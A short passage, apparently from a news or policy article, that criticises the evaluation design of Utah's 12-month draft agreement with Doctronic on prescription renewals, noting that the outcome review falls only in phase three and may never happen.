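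Utah could do something similar by following a random sample of patients for several months and comparing their test results and hospital visits with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions. The draft agreement includes a yearly review of clinical outcomes, but only in phase three, after physicians have stopped approving each renewal. The agreement lasts 12 months, and Doctronic spent at least seven of them in phase one, so unless Utah extends the trial, the agreement could end before that review takes place.
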